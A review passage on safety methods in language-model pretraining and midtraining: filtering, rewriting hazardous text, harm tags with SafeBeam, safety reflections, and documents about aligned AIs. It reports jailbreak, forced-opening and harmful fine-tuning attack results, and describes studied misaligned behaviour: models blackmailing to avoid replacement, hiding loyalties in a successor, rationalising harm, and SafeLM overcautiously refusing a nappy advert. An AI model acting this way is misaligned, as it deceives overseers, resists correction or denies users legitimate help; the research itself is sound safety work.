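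An older study suggests that filtering reduces a model's ability to recognize toxic text less than the 4chan experiment might imply. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed the most toxic 9% of a large text collection. The model's tendency to write toxic text fell by about 18%, while its ability to identify it fell by only about 1%.

### Rewriting the dangerous text

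A developer can also keep a hazardous subject in the pretraining data but change how the text treats it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. Its developers first gave every web document a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5. They had an OpenAI model score a sample and used the results to build two cheaper classifiers. They took the higher of the two classifiers' scores for each document because they preferred overrating a harmless page to missing a harmful one.

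Documents that scored 0 stayed unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote those scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining what was dangerous or wrong. It used a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lessons. For example, one web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, contained only a caption and website boilerplate. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and why people did it. The rewritten documents totaled about 100 billion tokens.

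The developers turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely declines, says why, and where possible suggests something better. They varied the speakers' names and jobs so that the model being trained wouldn't associate this behavior only with the words "user" and "assistant". Finally, they had the small Llama model turn these conversations into articles on the ethics of each case, which they called moral education.

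To find out what each ingredient contributed, Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on each mixture, gave all the models the same post-training, including ordinary safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The attack success rates after that last step were:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
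| With refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 23.0% |

The final figure is slightly uncertain, because the preprint's text gives it as 20.0% while two of its charts show 23.0%. The abstract of the version that Maini and colleagues published at NeurIPS reports only the overall fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, which also relies on SafeLM's harm tag and on SafeBeam, the text generation method that uses the tag.

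Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points from the safe-only model, the refusal conversations lowered it by another 8.5, and moral education by another 2.1, or 5.1 if the figure in the text is right. These results don't support Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education produced the largest gain. Moral education was also added last, when the model had already seen the same cases as refusals, so the experiment can't show what it would do alone.

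Supporters of exposure cite the second row most often. Training only on the safest documents made the model *more* likely to comply with harmful requests than training on the raw web did. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Immediately after post-training, the attack success rate was 1.6% for the model pretrained on raw text and 0.7% for the one pretrained with all the rewritten data. The base models, tested with half-finished harmful passages instead of requests, had scored 44.1% and 28.8%. The gap was therefore about 15 points in the base models, about 1 point after safety training, and nearly 16 points after fine-tuning on mathematics. The tests differ, so the similarity between the first and last gaps shouldn't be given too much weight, but fine-tuning on mathematics seems to have removed most of the later safety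 training and revealed the effects of pretraining.

The safer model doesn't seem to have become overcautious either. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, it was at least as helpful as the model pretrained on raw text.

### Facts and habits

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that deletion worked well for biology but backfired for SafeLM because the developers were trying to prevent different things. Knowing which mutations make a virus spread through the air requires precise information from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't work it out. Agreeing to a harmful request requires no special information, because any model that can follow instructions can begin an answer with "Sure", and it learns to do so from text that no filter would remove.

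They tested the idea on two of the SafeLM team's own models, one pretrained on raw text and one on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that opened with several examples of compliance. The models were small, so this is modest support, but it also fits Rathi and Radford's results. A filter can remove medical vocabulary almost completely, whereas the words in an abusive message or a fraudulent email appear in all kinds of text.

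O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on hazardous biology so that the facts were wrong. They mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain. The false papers gave almost no benefit beyond plain deletion, and on several tests the models' scores went up. The researchers suspect text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

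Rewriting like SafeLM's deliberately keeps the true facts, so it offers little protection against someone seeking them. A developer might therefore sensibly delete a narrow range of weapons-related science and rewrite the much larger amount of text about violence, fraud and hatred, though none of these studies tried that combination.

### The stage or the amount

SafeLM's results don't show that pretraining is the right stage for this material. All the models in the comparison received the same safety examples in post-training, but the best of them had also trained on tens of billions of tokens about harm and how to respond to it. Perhaps training on that much material would make any model as robust, whatever the stage. Anthropic sharply reduced misconduct in a finished model with 3 million tokens of ethical advice, so at least a small amount of late training can have a large effect. But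 those tests concerned an agent's own actions, and nobody fine-tuned the model on mathematics afterwards.

Sam and colleagues, who include several of SafeLM's developers, came closest to separating the effect of when a model sees safety material from the effect of how much it sees. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models switched from safe documents to the mixture with rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth saw only safe documents. But the models that switched later also saw less safety material, since the three trained on 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of the mixture respectively.

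With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that switched at 20% or 60%, and the one with only safe documents was the least safe, in line with SafeLM's 43.8%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start held up best and the 60% start no longer did well, so amount alone can't explain the results. Sam and colleagues guess that a model may need to understand language and the world before it can absorb lessons about harm, and that earlier lessons may teach only shallow rules. Their experiments don't test this.

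The order of the data evidently matters. But even the latest start gave the model hundreds of billions of tokens of the mixture, far more than any post-training run would contain, so the study provides little evidence about how pretraining compares with post-training. Testing that would require giving the same safety documents to one model early in pretraining, to another in midtraining and to a third after post-training, then fine-tuning all three on the same harmless data.

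The one clear advantage of an early start was that it made the model easier to steer. When the researchers used SafeBeam to steer the models away from harmful continuations, the model trained with the harm tag from the beginning usually gave the safest output. The exception was an automated search for adversarial text, which the models with 20% and 60% starts resisted much better, even with SafeBeam.

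Linear probes showed the same pattern as steerability. The earlier the safety material began, the better a probe on the model's last layer could separate safe web text from unsafe, and the harm tag widened the difference. So the model whose safety material started at 0% represented harm most distinctly, but it did not behave most safely with ordinary generation.

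## Training models to flag hazards as they predict text

The harm tag that made those models easier to steer is one way to write judgments about danger into training text. Next-token prediction trains a model to predict whatever its text contains, so making those judgments becomes part of prediction. If a developer adds the word "unsafe" after each paragraph of an arson manual, the model still learns about arson, but it also learns to predict the label. Its loss on the label is the usual −log p, where p is the probability it gave to "unsafe", so the loss is higher when that probability is low.

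The position of a hazard label strongly affects what the model learns. If the label comes before a passage, the model learns what kind of text follows that label, so the label works as an instruction. When the label comes after the passage, the model has to infer it from what it has just read, which is much closer to recognising a hazard.

### Control tokens

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put the label before the text it describes. They split web text into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a small classifier for toxic comments. They placed a special token meaning "good" before the acceptable sentences and one meaning "bad" before the rest. The model learned to predict the whole sequence, including the tokens. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" token. The model could therefore learn from toxic sentences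 without imitating them later.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards. The average toxicity of their output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues also tested the method on unwanted text containing personal information or badly formatted Python code. Deleting the offending documents reduced unwanted output about as well, but on two of the three tasks it harmed general ability more than any other method they tried.

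They also tested adding the tokens later in training. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0018 when only the second half of training used the tokens, compared with 0.0013 when all of it did. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to extract as much personal information from the model trained with the tokens from the start as it got from a fine-tuned model in one round, but it was still making progress after the tenth.

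Detoxify scored both the training text and the model's outputs. A model that had only learned which sentences Detoxify rates as toxic would get an excellent score, so the twelvefold improvement in toxicity is weaker evidence than it seems.

Labels in front of training text have since been used for a purpose unrelated to safety. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put a line stating the type, language, domain and source before each training text, because this makes the text easier to predict. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, they kept the line but stopped training the model to predict it.

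A control token has an obvious weakness, which is that it sits in the same stream as everything else the model reads. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a formula. If f is the kind of text the model takes itself to be continuing, an ordinary model predicts

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text), summed over all f.

The second factor depends on the text, so anyone who writes part of the text can shift it. For example, a few paragraphs in the style of a hostile forum make the model expect more of the same. Mancelle-3B receives f through a separate channel, which the model can read but the text cannot alter. The channel also carries 844 features of the upcoming text instead of one good-or-bad label. Mancelle-3B withstood adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models. However, the channel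 is a control for the developer, and training does not mark any of the features as dangerous.

### SafeLM's harmfulness tag

Maini and colleagues inserted a tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in passages their classifiers had scored as unsafe. The number of tags equaled 5% of the passage's length in tokens. Safe passages got no tags. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give the tag a probability of about 5% at every point in an unsafe passage and about 0% everywhere else. The team also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

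The tag's probability does nothing by itself, so some software has to read it. That is the job of SafeBeam, which modifies a standard way of generating text called beam search. In beam search, the software keeps several drafts at once, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a check at every step:

1. Extend each draft with several likely next tokens, which gives a set of candidates.
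2. For each candidate, look up the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the other half, keep the most probable candidates as the new drafts.

Suppose the text so far is "The neighbour's dog barks all night. To stop it, you could", and the software keeps two drafts. The numbers below are invented. The real algorithm adds one token at a time, but the candidates here are whole phrases for readability.

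| Candidate | Probability | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| put poison in its food | 0.35 | 4.4% |
| talk to the neighbour | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| throw stones at it | 0.20 | 3.1% |
| wear earplugs | 0.10 | 0.2% |

Ordinary beam search would keep the continuations about poison and talking to the neighbour, and it would output the one about poison if generation stopped there. SafeBeam discards the continuations about poison and stones because they have the two highest tag probabilities. It keeps the other two and would output "talk to the neighbour".

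The rule compares candidates with each other and has no fixed threshold. If all four candidates were cruel, it would still keep two. In a cake recipe, SafeBeam would discard half the candidates over differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point, which lowers quality somewhat without making the text any safer.

### How much SafeBeam contributes

SafeLM's headline result is a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Changes to the data lowered the rate to 23.0%. The remaining drop, nearly half of the total, requires SafeBeam, which changes how the software picks tokens. Anyone who downloads the weights and generates text normally, without SafeBeam, gets the model with the 23.0% rate. In the base model, SafeBeam lowered the rate from 28.8% to 11.6%.

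SafeBeam also makes the model refuse somewhat more often, because the model sometimes generates the tag as the next token. Generation then stops, and the developer has to substitute a stock refusal. Sam and colleagues found that models trained with the tag from early in pretraining refused slightly more harmless instructions under SafeBeam than models that got it later. When the early-tag models did answer, their answers were more often helpful, perhaps because the tag had become a more accurate signal of harm.

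Maini and colleagues argue that the tag must be included in pretraining. After the mathematics fine-tuning, their tagged model had an attack success rate of about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and was trained with the tag only during instruction tuning. I would not attribute the whole 22-point gap to early tagging. The 8% matches the result for the full SafeLM recipe, which includes the rewritten data, and that data lowered the rate by almost 16 points without SafeBeam. A fair test would be to pretrain two models on the same rewritten text, with tags in only one model's data.

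### Safety reflections

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method that puts the judgment after the text. This is a different team from the one that added 4chan posts to pretraining data.

1. Split each document into sentences and merge neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words.
2. Run a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on every segment.
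3. Insert the classifier's verdict after the segment, between two markers that set it apart from the text. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence.
4. After each "Unsafe", add the token that normally ends a document. The rest of the document still follows, but the model learns that an unsafe verdict means stop.
5. Treat the answers in the post-training data the same way, and begin each answer with a verdict on the user's request.

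The finished model writes up to about 100 words, assesses them, and then continues or stops, without a special decoding rule. This resembles the reset token from post-training, except that the model was trained to do it on all of its pretraining text. SafeLM's tags, by contrast, are placed at random and can come before the harmful words they are meant to mark.

One of the team's sample passages comes from an old account of a debate about a war against Native Americans. In paraphrase, with the classifier's labels:

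| Segment | Label |
|---|---|
| The next subject of debate was the policy of the war. | Safe |
| One side held that the Indians were as harmless as young children, and that none of them would ever steal a horse, | Controversial: unethical acts |
| burn a house or take a scalp, and that they would honour any treaty. | Violent |

The last label is a mistake, or at least a very literal reading, because the speaker is denying that there would be any violence. The segment also starts mid-sentence, which probably made it harder to classify.

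In one test of the trained model, the researchers asked how to break into a car and forced the reply to begin with a first step about making a wedge. The model added a confused line about plastic parts, labelled its own text as unsafe because it concerned a non-violent crime, and stopped.

More frequent verdicts work better. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, an attack of this kind succeeded 21% of the time with 100-word segments and 33% with 1,000-word segments. Even with the shorter segments, a model can write a paragraph of harmful text before judging any of it, so a careful provider would hold back each segment until the model has judged it.

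Labelling takes more compute than post-training but less than pretraining a large model. Li and colleagues estimate that processing 100 billion tokens takes about 3,200 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

### Harmful answers from harmless text

One argument for reflections is that cleaning the data can never be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. To test this, Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, a world of 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health outcomes. Some statements run forward, from a drug to what it does, and others run in reverse, from an outcome to a drug that produces it. Only reverse statements with a bad outcome count as harmful, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". The forward version, "drug B leads to heart failure", counts as a useful warning about side effects.

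The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then trained them to refuse harmful questions. They pretrained the baseline model on all of the data and four others on altered versions of it. They then attacked the models in two ways, by forcing the opening of the reply and by fine-tuning on harmless questions. An attack succeeded if the model named a drug that would cause the harm.

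| Change to the training text | Forced opening | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Every mention of a bad outcome deleted | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Harmful statements rewritten to call the outcome dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements deleted, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first row supports the argument. That model's training data never stated that heart failure can be caused by drug B, but it included the forward statement, and the model had learned from harmless examples how to reverse such statements. Deleting every bad outcome prevented this, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model with reflections scored 75.0%.

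This result makes the success of deletion in *Deep Ignorance* harder to generalize. Removing documents works when the model can't infer the missing fact from what remains, and developers may find it hard to predict which facts it can't infer. But real pathogens are much harder to reason about than a lookup table of invented drugs, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

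The rewriting result deserves less weight. MedSafetyWorld's rewriting inserted the same fact into a template that calls it dangerous, while SafeLM's developers produced varied explanations, lessons and refusals. MedSafetyWorld's rewritten text also still contained the harmful fact, and the researchers were testing whether the model would reveal it.

### Pretraining, post-training or both

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Even before post-training, the model with reflections continued the beginnings of harmful passages harmfully 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model.

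The most useful experiment compared models trained with reflections in neither of the two stages, either one, or both. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the finished models complied with under two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of the reply. In the other, a program searches for a string of odd text that makes the model comply when added to the request.

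| Stages with reflections | Forced opening | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Adding reflections only in pretraining did not help once the model had been through ordinary post-training, and in one column it appears to have done harm. That column may just be noisy, since the first two rows barely differed on another set of requests (21.2% and 22.4%). Either way, the behaviour the base model had been trained on for 100 billion tokens did not carry over to an assistant whose post-training examples lacked it.

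Most of the protection came from post-training. Using reflections only at that stage cut compliance under the forced opening by nearly 47 percentage points, and adding them to pretraining cut it by another 10. The addition to pretraining is still worthwhile because it removed more than half of the remaining failures.

Pretraining also made the verdicts more accurate. The team tested both models on responses from four safety benchmarks. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that a model labels unsafe, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct.

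| Stages with reflections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.35% | 97.75% |
| Both | 91.22% | 94.89% |

Out of 1,000 unsafe responses, the model with reflections in both stages would catch about 912 and the other about 804. But about 5% of its alarms are false, compared with about 2% for the other. That seems a good tradeoff for a chatbot, where a false alarm interrupts one answer, although someone who asks about medication or crime every day might disagree.

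Two things complicate the case for pretraining. First, the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of repetition. With a verdict at least every 100 words, 100 billion tokens contain more than 700 million verdicts, far more than any post-training set. Second, the benefit may depend on model size. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and those trained with reflections in both stages did best at every size. But models with reflections only in post-training improved quickly as they grew. The researchers suggest that a larger model may need reflections only in the later part of pretraining.

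A related experiment supports that suggestion. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments on the values at stake into about 10% of their pretraining documents. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments at the end. The second model resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, at least as well as the first. Starting early did help with other things, such as the model's choices in moral dilemmas. The benefits shrank when post-training didn't match the comments, much as they vanished in Li's experiment.

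### When someone else controls the model

Li and colleagues designed their method for a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune through an online service. As a precaution, the company can add about 30 of its own post-training examples to the customer's data. It can also end every prompt with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model has to judge the request first.

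With both precautions, the attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.50%. The 79.50% rate is no better than those of SafeLM and the ordinary model, which both exceeded 75% after the harmful fine-tuning.

If a customer fine-tunes the model on examples without verdicts, it learns to answer without them, so its answers never trigger the stop. A version of the method that adds a short note after each verdict about what comes next in the text cut the success of forced openings to 0.3%, but it did worse after unprotected fine-tuning on mathematics, at 33.5%.

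Safety Reflection Pretraining builds safety in during pretraining, but that safety doesn't survive later fine-tuning unaided. This is a serious failure for open-weight models, because nobody can force outside users to include the 30 examples when they fine-tune. A company that runs its own model has less to worry about, and the 0% is a strong result for such a small precaution.

### Learning about danger or copying a classifier

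Every method here gets its judgments from an automatic labeller, so the model may be learning what that labeller flags rather than what is dangerous. The model trained with reflections in both stages caught 91.22% of the unsafe benchmark responses, close to the 91.3% caught by Qwen3Guard, the classifier that labelled its training text.

That is what successful copying would look like, but it isn't proof, because the model and the classifier could each miss 9% of the cases and miss different ones. Comparing their mistakes on passages that people have labelled by hand would be more informative. If the model repeats the classifier's errors, it has learned the classifier. If it gets many of the passages the classifier got wrong right, it has drawn on something else, presumably what it learned about the world from the rest of its text. Training on hundreds of millions of labels should average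 out random mistakes, but the model would still learn systematic ones, such as treating any mention of scalping as violence.

The classifier has systematic faults. It recognised 98% of the unsafe requests in the benchmarks but wrongly flagged about 37% of the safe ones. The trained model still gave a helpful response to 96% of 300 everyday instructions, slightly more than the ordinary model did, even though it starts every answer with a verdict on the request. SafeLM responded helpfully to 89%, and refused to help with an advertisement for nappies. However, everyday instructions seldom sound dangerous, so this test would miss most of the requests that the classifier gets wrong.

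The probe results for the harm tag have a similar weakness. Sam and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the data for their probes, with the same scoring rubric that the tagging classifiers were based on. The cleaner separation in tagged models is therefore partly a sign that they had learned the rubric.

If the model only learns to copy the classifier's labels, a developer could instead run the classifier next to the model and check each segment as it appears. Recall would be about the same, and fine-tuning the model would not disable the classifier. To justify relabelling a pretraining corpus, the model's own flags would have to be better than the separate classifier's, for instance by catching harms that a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier is too weak to recognise. I think this comparison matters most for the method.

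The choice of labeller also limits which hazards a model can learn to flag. Qwen3Guard detects harmful content such as violence and crime. "Put the box of tissues on the stove" contains neither, so a household robot trained on such labels would learn to classify the sentence as safe, even if the burner is on. A developer could instead use a stronger model to mark the point in a story where somebody leaves a pan of oil unattended on the stove. The model in training would then have to learn to flag the danger before the text mentions a fire.

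## Teaching models during pretraining how an AI should behave

A model can learn to label a paragraph "unsafe" without learning what an AI should do in response. If a household robot predicts that unattended cooking oil is dangerous, but also predicts that robots carry on laying the table, recognizing the danger won't protect the cook. Some researchers therefore want pretraining to teach models both to recognize hazards and to expect AIs to treat them with care.

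They argue that when a prompt describes a base model as an AI, the model predicts what an AI would do next, based on the text about AIs in its training data. That text includes stories about HAL 9000 and Skynet, as well as research papers about models that deceive their developers. Training on it could therefore make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its developers and users intend. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

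Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role, written P(action | situation, role). This prior can change while the model's knowledge of the situation stays the same.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

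Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and a second on text from which a blocklist had removed most documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves either well or badly, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. The documents took many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots.

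The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The synthetic documents describe similar situations, with about 2,800 examples of good behavior per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents matched them.

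The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results for the article questions, which were asked without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer).

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
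| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned AIs added in a short stage after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones. SafeLM's results were similar, since deleting harmful text worked less well than adding text that dealt with it well. A model that has read almost nothing about AIs in dangerous situations has little basis for predicting what a good AI would do in one.

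The ordinary model's 45% is weaker evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than it looks, because random guessing would give 50%. The model may have learned no firm pattern for how AIs behave. But the fall to 31% after filtering suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models more misaligned.

### What remained after post-training

All the models then received the same post-training: 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training. The gap between the ordinary model and the one shown aligned AIs throughout pretraining shrank from 36 percentage points to 22, which is still large. The second model got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about harmful requests from users, while the pretraining documents were about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power.

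The model that had read about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary one, at 27%. The researchers suggest that early exposure made bad behaviour easier to correct, as it seemed to in the 4chan experiment. But when they added the documents about misaligned AIs only in midtraining or just after it, the rate after post-training was about 45%.

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base-model training, gives most of the benefit. This is clearly true of the base models, but after post-training the midtraining-only model kept only about half of the improvement, or about 80% when it was instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model given the short extra stage, with 500 million tokens of synthetic text and 500 million of ordinary text, kept about 90% without that prompt. So a developer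 probably doesn't need to train a model from scratch, but the results depend on the details in ways that nobody has explained.

The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout, and to 47% with either late method. The largest losses were on easy science questions (85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%), which a household robot needs to recognise hazards. But the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs lost about as much on the physical reasoning test, so good behaviour in the documents is unlikely to be the cause. With only one training run per model, some of the loss may be noise.

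The released Olmo 3 model of about the same size scored 15% on the article questions, close to the best results in the last column. It had about ten times as much pretraining text and more elaborate post-training. The synthetic documents may therefore be a way to reach, with less training, a level of alignment that a stronger conventional recipe also reaches.

### Awareness of risk, or a description of how AIs answer?

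The multiple-choice questions describe the danger and offer a safe way to avoid it, so at most they test whether a model recognises a hazard when asked, which is the second of the four grades of risk awareness. They also can't distinguish a model that fails to recognise the hazard from one that recognises it and chooses the misaligned action anyway. When Tice and colleagues checked the questions on GPT-5.2, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The model could evidently tell the two actions apart in both cases, and only its assigned role had changed.

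The fall on the textbook questions shows that the models had not simply memorised answers. But those questions have the same author, format and subject as the others, and the models had practised multiple-choice questions in midtraining. A model could do well on them by learning that AIs in such dilemmas give up power, tell the truth and accept oversight.

The researchers' further tests mostly suggest that the effect is narrow. They added 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. This worked much less well than adding documents about specific dilemmas. On a personality test, also multiple-choice, the base model trained on text about aligned AIs scored lower for manipulativeness and psychopathy than the ordinary model, but post-training removed most of the difference.

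They also fine-tuned the finished models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All the models showed this effect in open-ended conversation, and no pretraining mixture consistently reduced it. One model trained on text about aligned AIs throughout pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Fine-tuning on harmless Python and multiple-choice data left the gains from pretraining largely intact.

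OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the most direct test of whether the effect carries over to realistic situations. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of Tice's aligned or misaligned documents, and kept a third copy that saw neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have hidden the difference between them.

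On Tice's questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In realistic chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the untreated copy. The misaligned copy even did better than the aligned one on a test of concern for human well-being, while the aligned copy did better on a blackmail scenario. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had about the same average score.

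OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model. If so, part of the benefit comes from the model knowing what can go wrong, which is closer to risk awareness than expecting AIs to behave well is. However, the experiment used only one set of documents, and OpenAI remains interested in other kinds. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now accepts that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when a model goes through production post-training. It has moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining and is studying which starting points best withstand long reinforcement learning.

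### Model Spec Midtraining

Tice's documents mostly show what an AI does in particular situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on documents discussing a model spec, the text in which a developer sets out how its model should behave and why. They reason that examples alone are ambiguous because many principles could explain the same good answers.

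In one experiment, two copies of a small base model were trained on different documents before receiving identical fine-tuning on preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to affordability, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

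The more serious experiment used the kind of dilemma in which earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail. An AI that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning that followed used only short conversations without tools.

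| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning on conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Training on the 41 million tokens of documents also let the researchers reach similar performance with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data. With enough examples that included reasoning, though, fine-tuning alone also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero. For that model, the documents may reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed without achieving anything that post-training can't.

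These results are also weaker evidence about early training than the name *Model Spec Midtraining* suggests. On the forum LessWrong, a co-author explained that the agent tests started from chat models because the team wanted to know whether the method could help production models, though the cheese experiment used base models. A reader had asked about the order of training because a model that already knows it is an AI might treat the documents as a guide to what its trainers want to see, and play along.

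The content of the spec mattered too. With a bare list of five rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the quality of the reasons in training examples matters.

Model Spec Midtraining mainly teaches conduct, but this spec also taught a model to recognise one hazard, that self-preservation can bias its own reasoning. The test is more demanding than Tice's because the agent has to discover the chance to do harm and then decline it. The test gives no evidence about dangers from other sources, such as a lit stove.

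### Constitutional principles in midtraining

Researchers at Oxford and Geodesic Research have tested a similar approach with broader principles. Desiree Cho, a doctoral student at Oxford, led the study, and her coauthors include Tice and Radmard. They midtrained models on data based on Anthropic's constitution, then compared them with a control model immediately after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

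The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (September 2026) reports more durable alignment on several tests, including unfamiliar questions about AI safety, and less blackmail in experimental scenarios. The models' capabilities did not fall significantly. Some advantages faded, particularly when the models faced pressure or conflicting values, which is when an agent would need the principles most. Including constitutional material also seemed to matter more than how the researchers organised it.

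The constitutional data also teaches models how to behave, but a model could learn from a constitution that it should avoid causing harm and still fail to notice that its next action would be harmful. The reported tests cover an AI's values and its own misconduct, so they don't show whether the data helped models spot hazards in the world.

### When models know the rules but don't follow them

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such documents shape behaviour. They invented a task in which a model picks a crew and ship for a trading voyage, either by following a seven-clause charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest-crew rule led to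 the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew was picked over the charter's choice. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the clauses, and it stated a preference for the rules over profit about as often as before. After reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the profitable crew anyway. Interviewing these models would not have been enough to detect the change in behavior.

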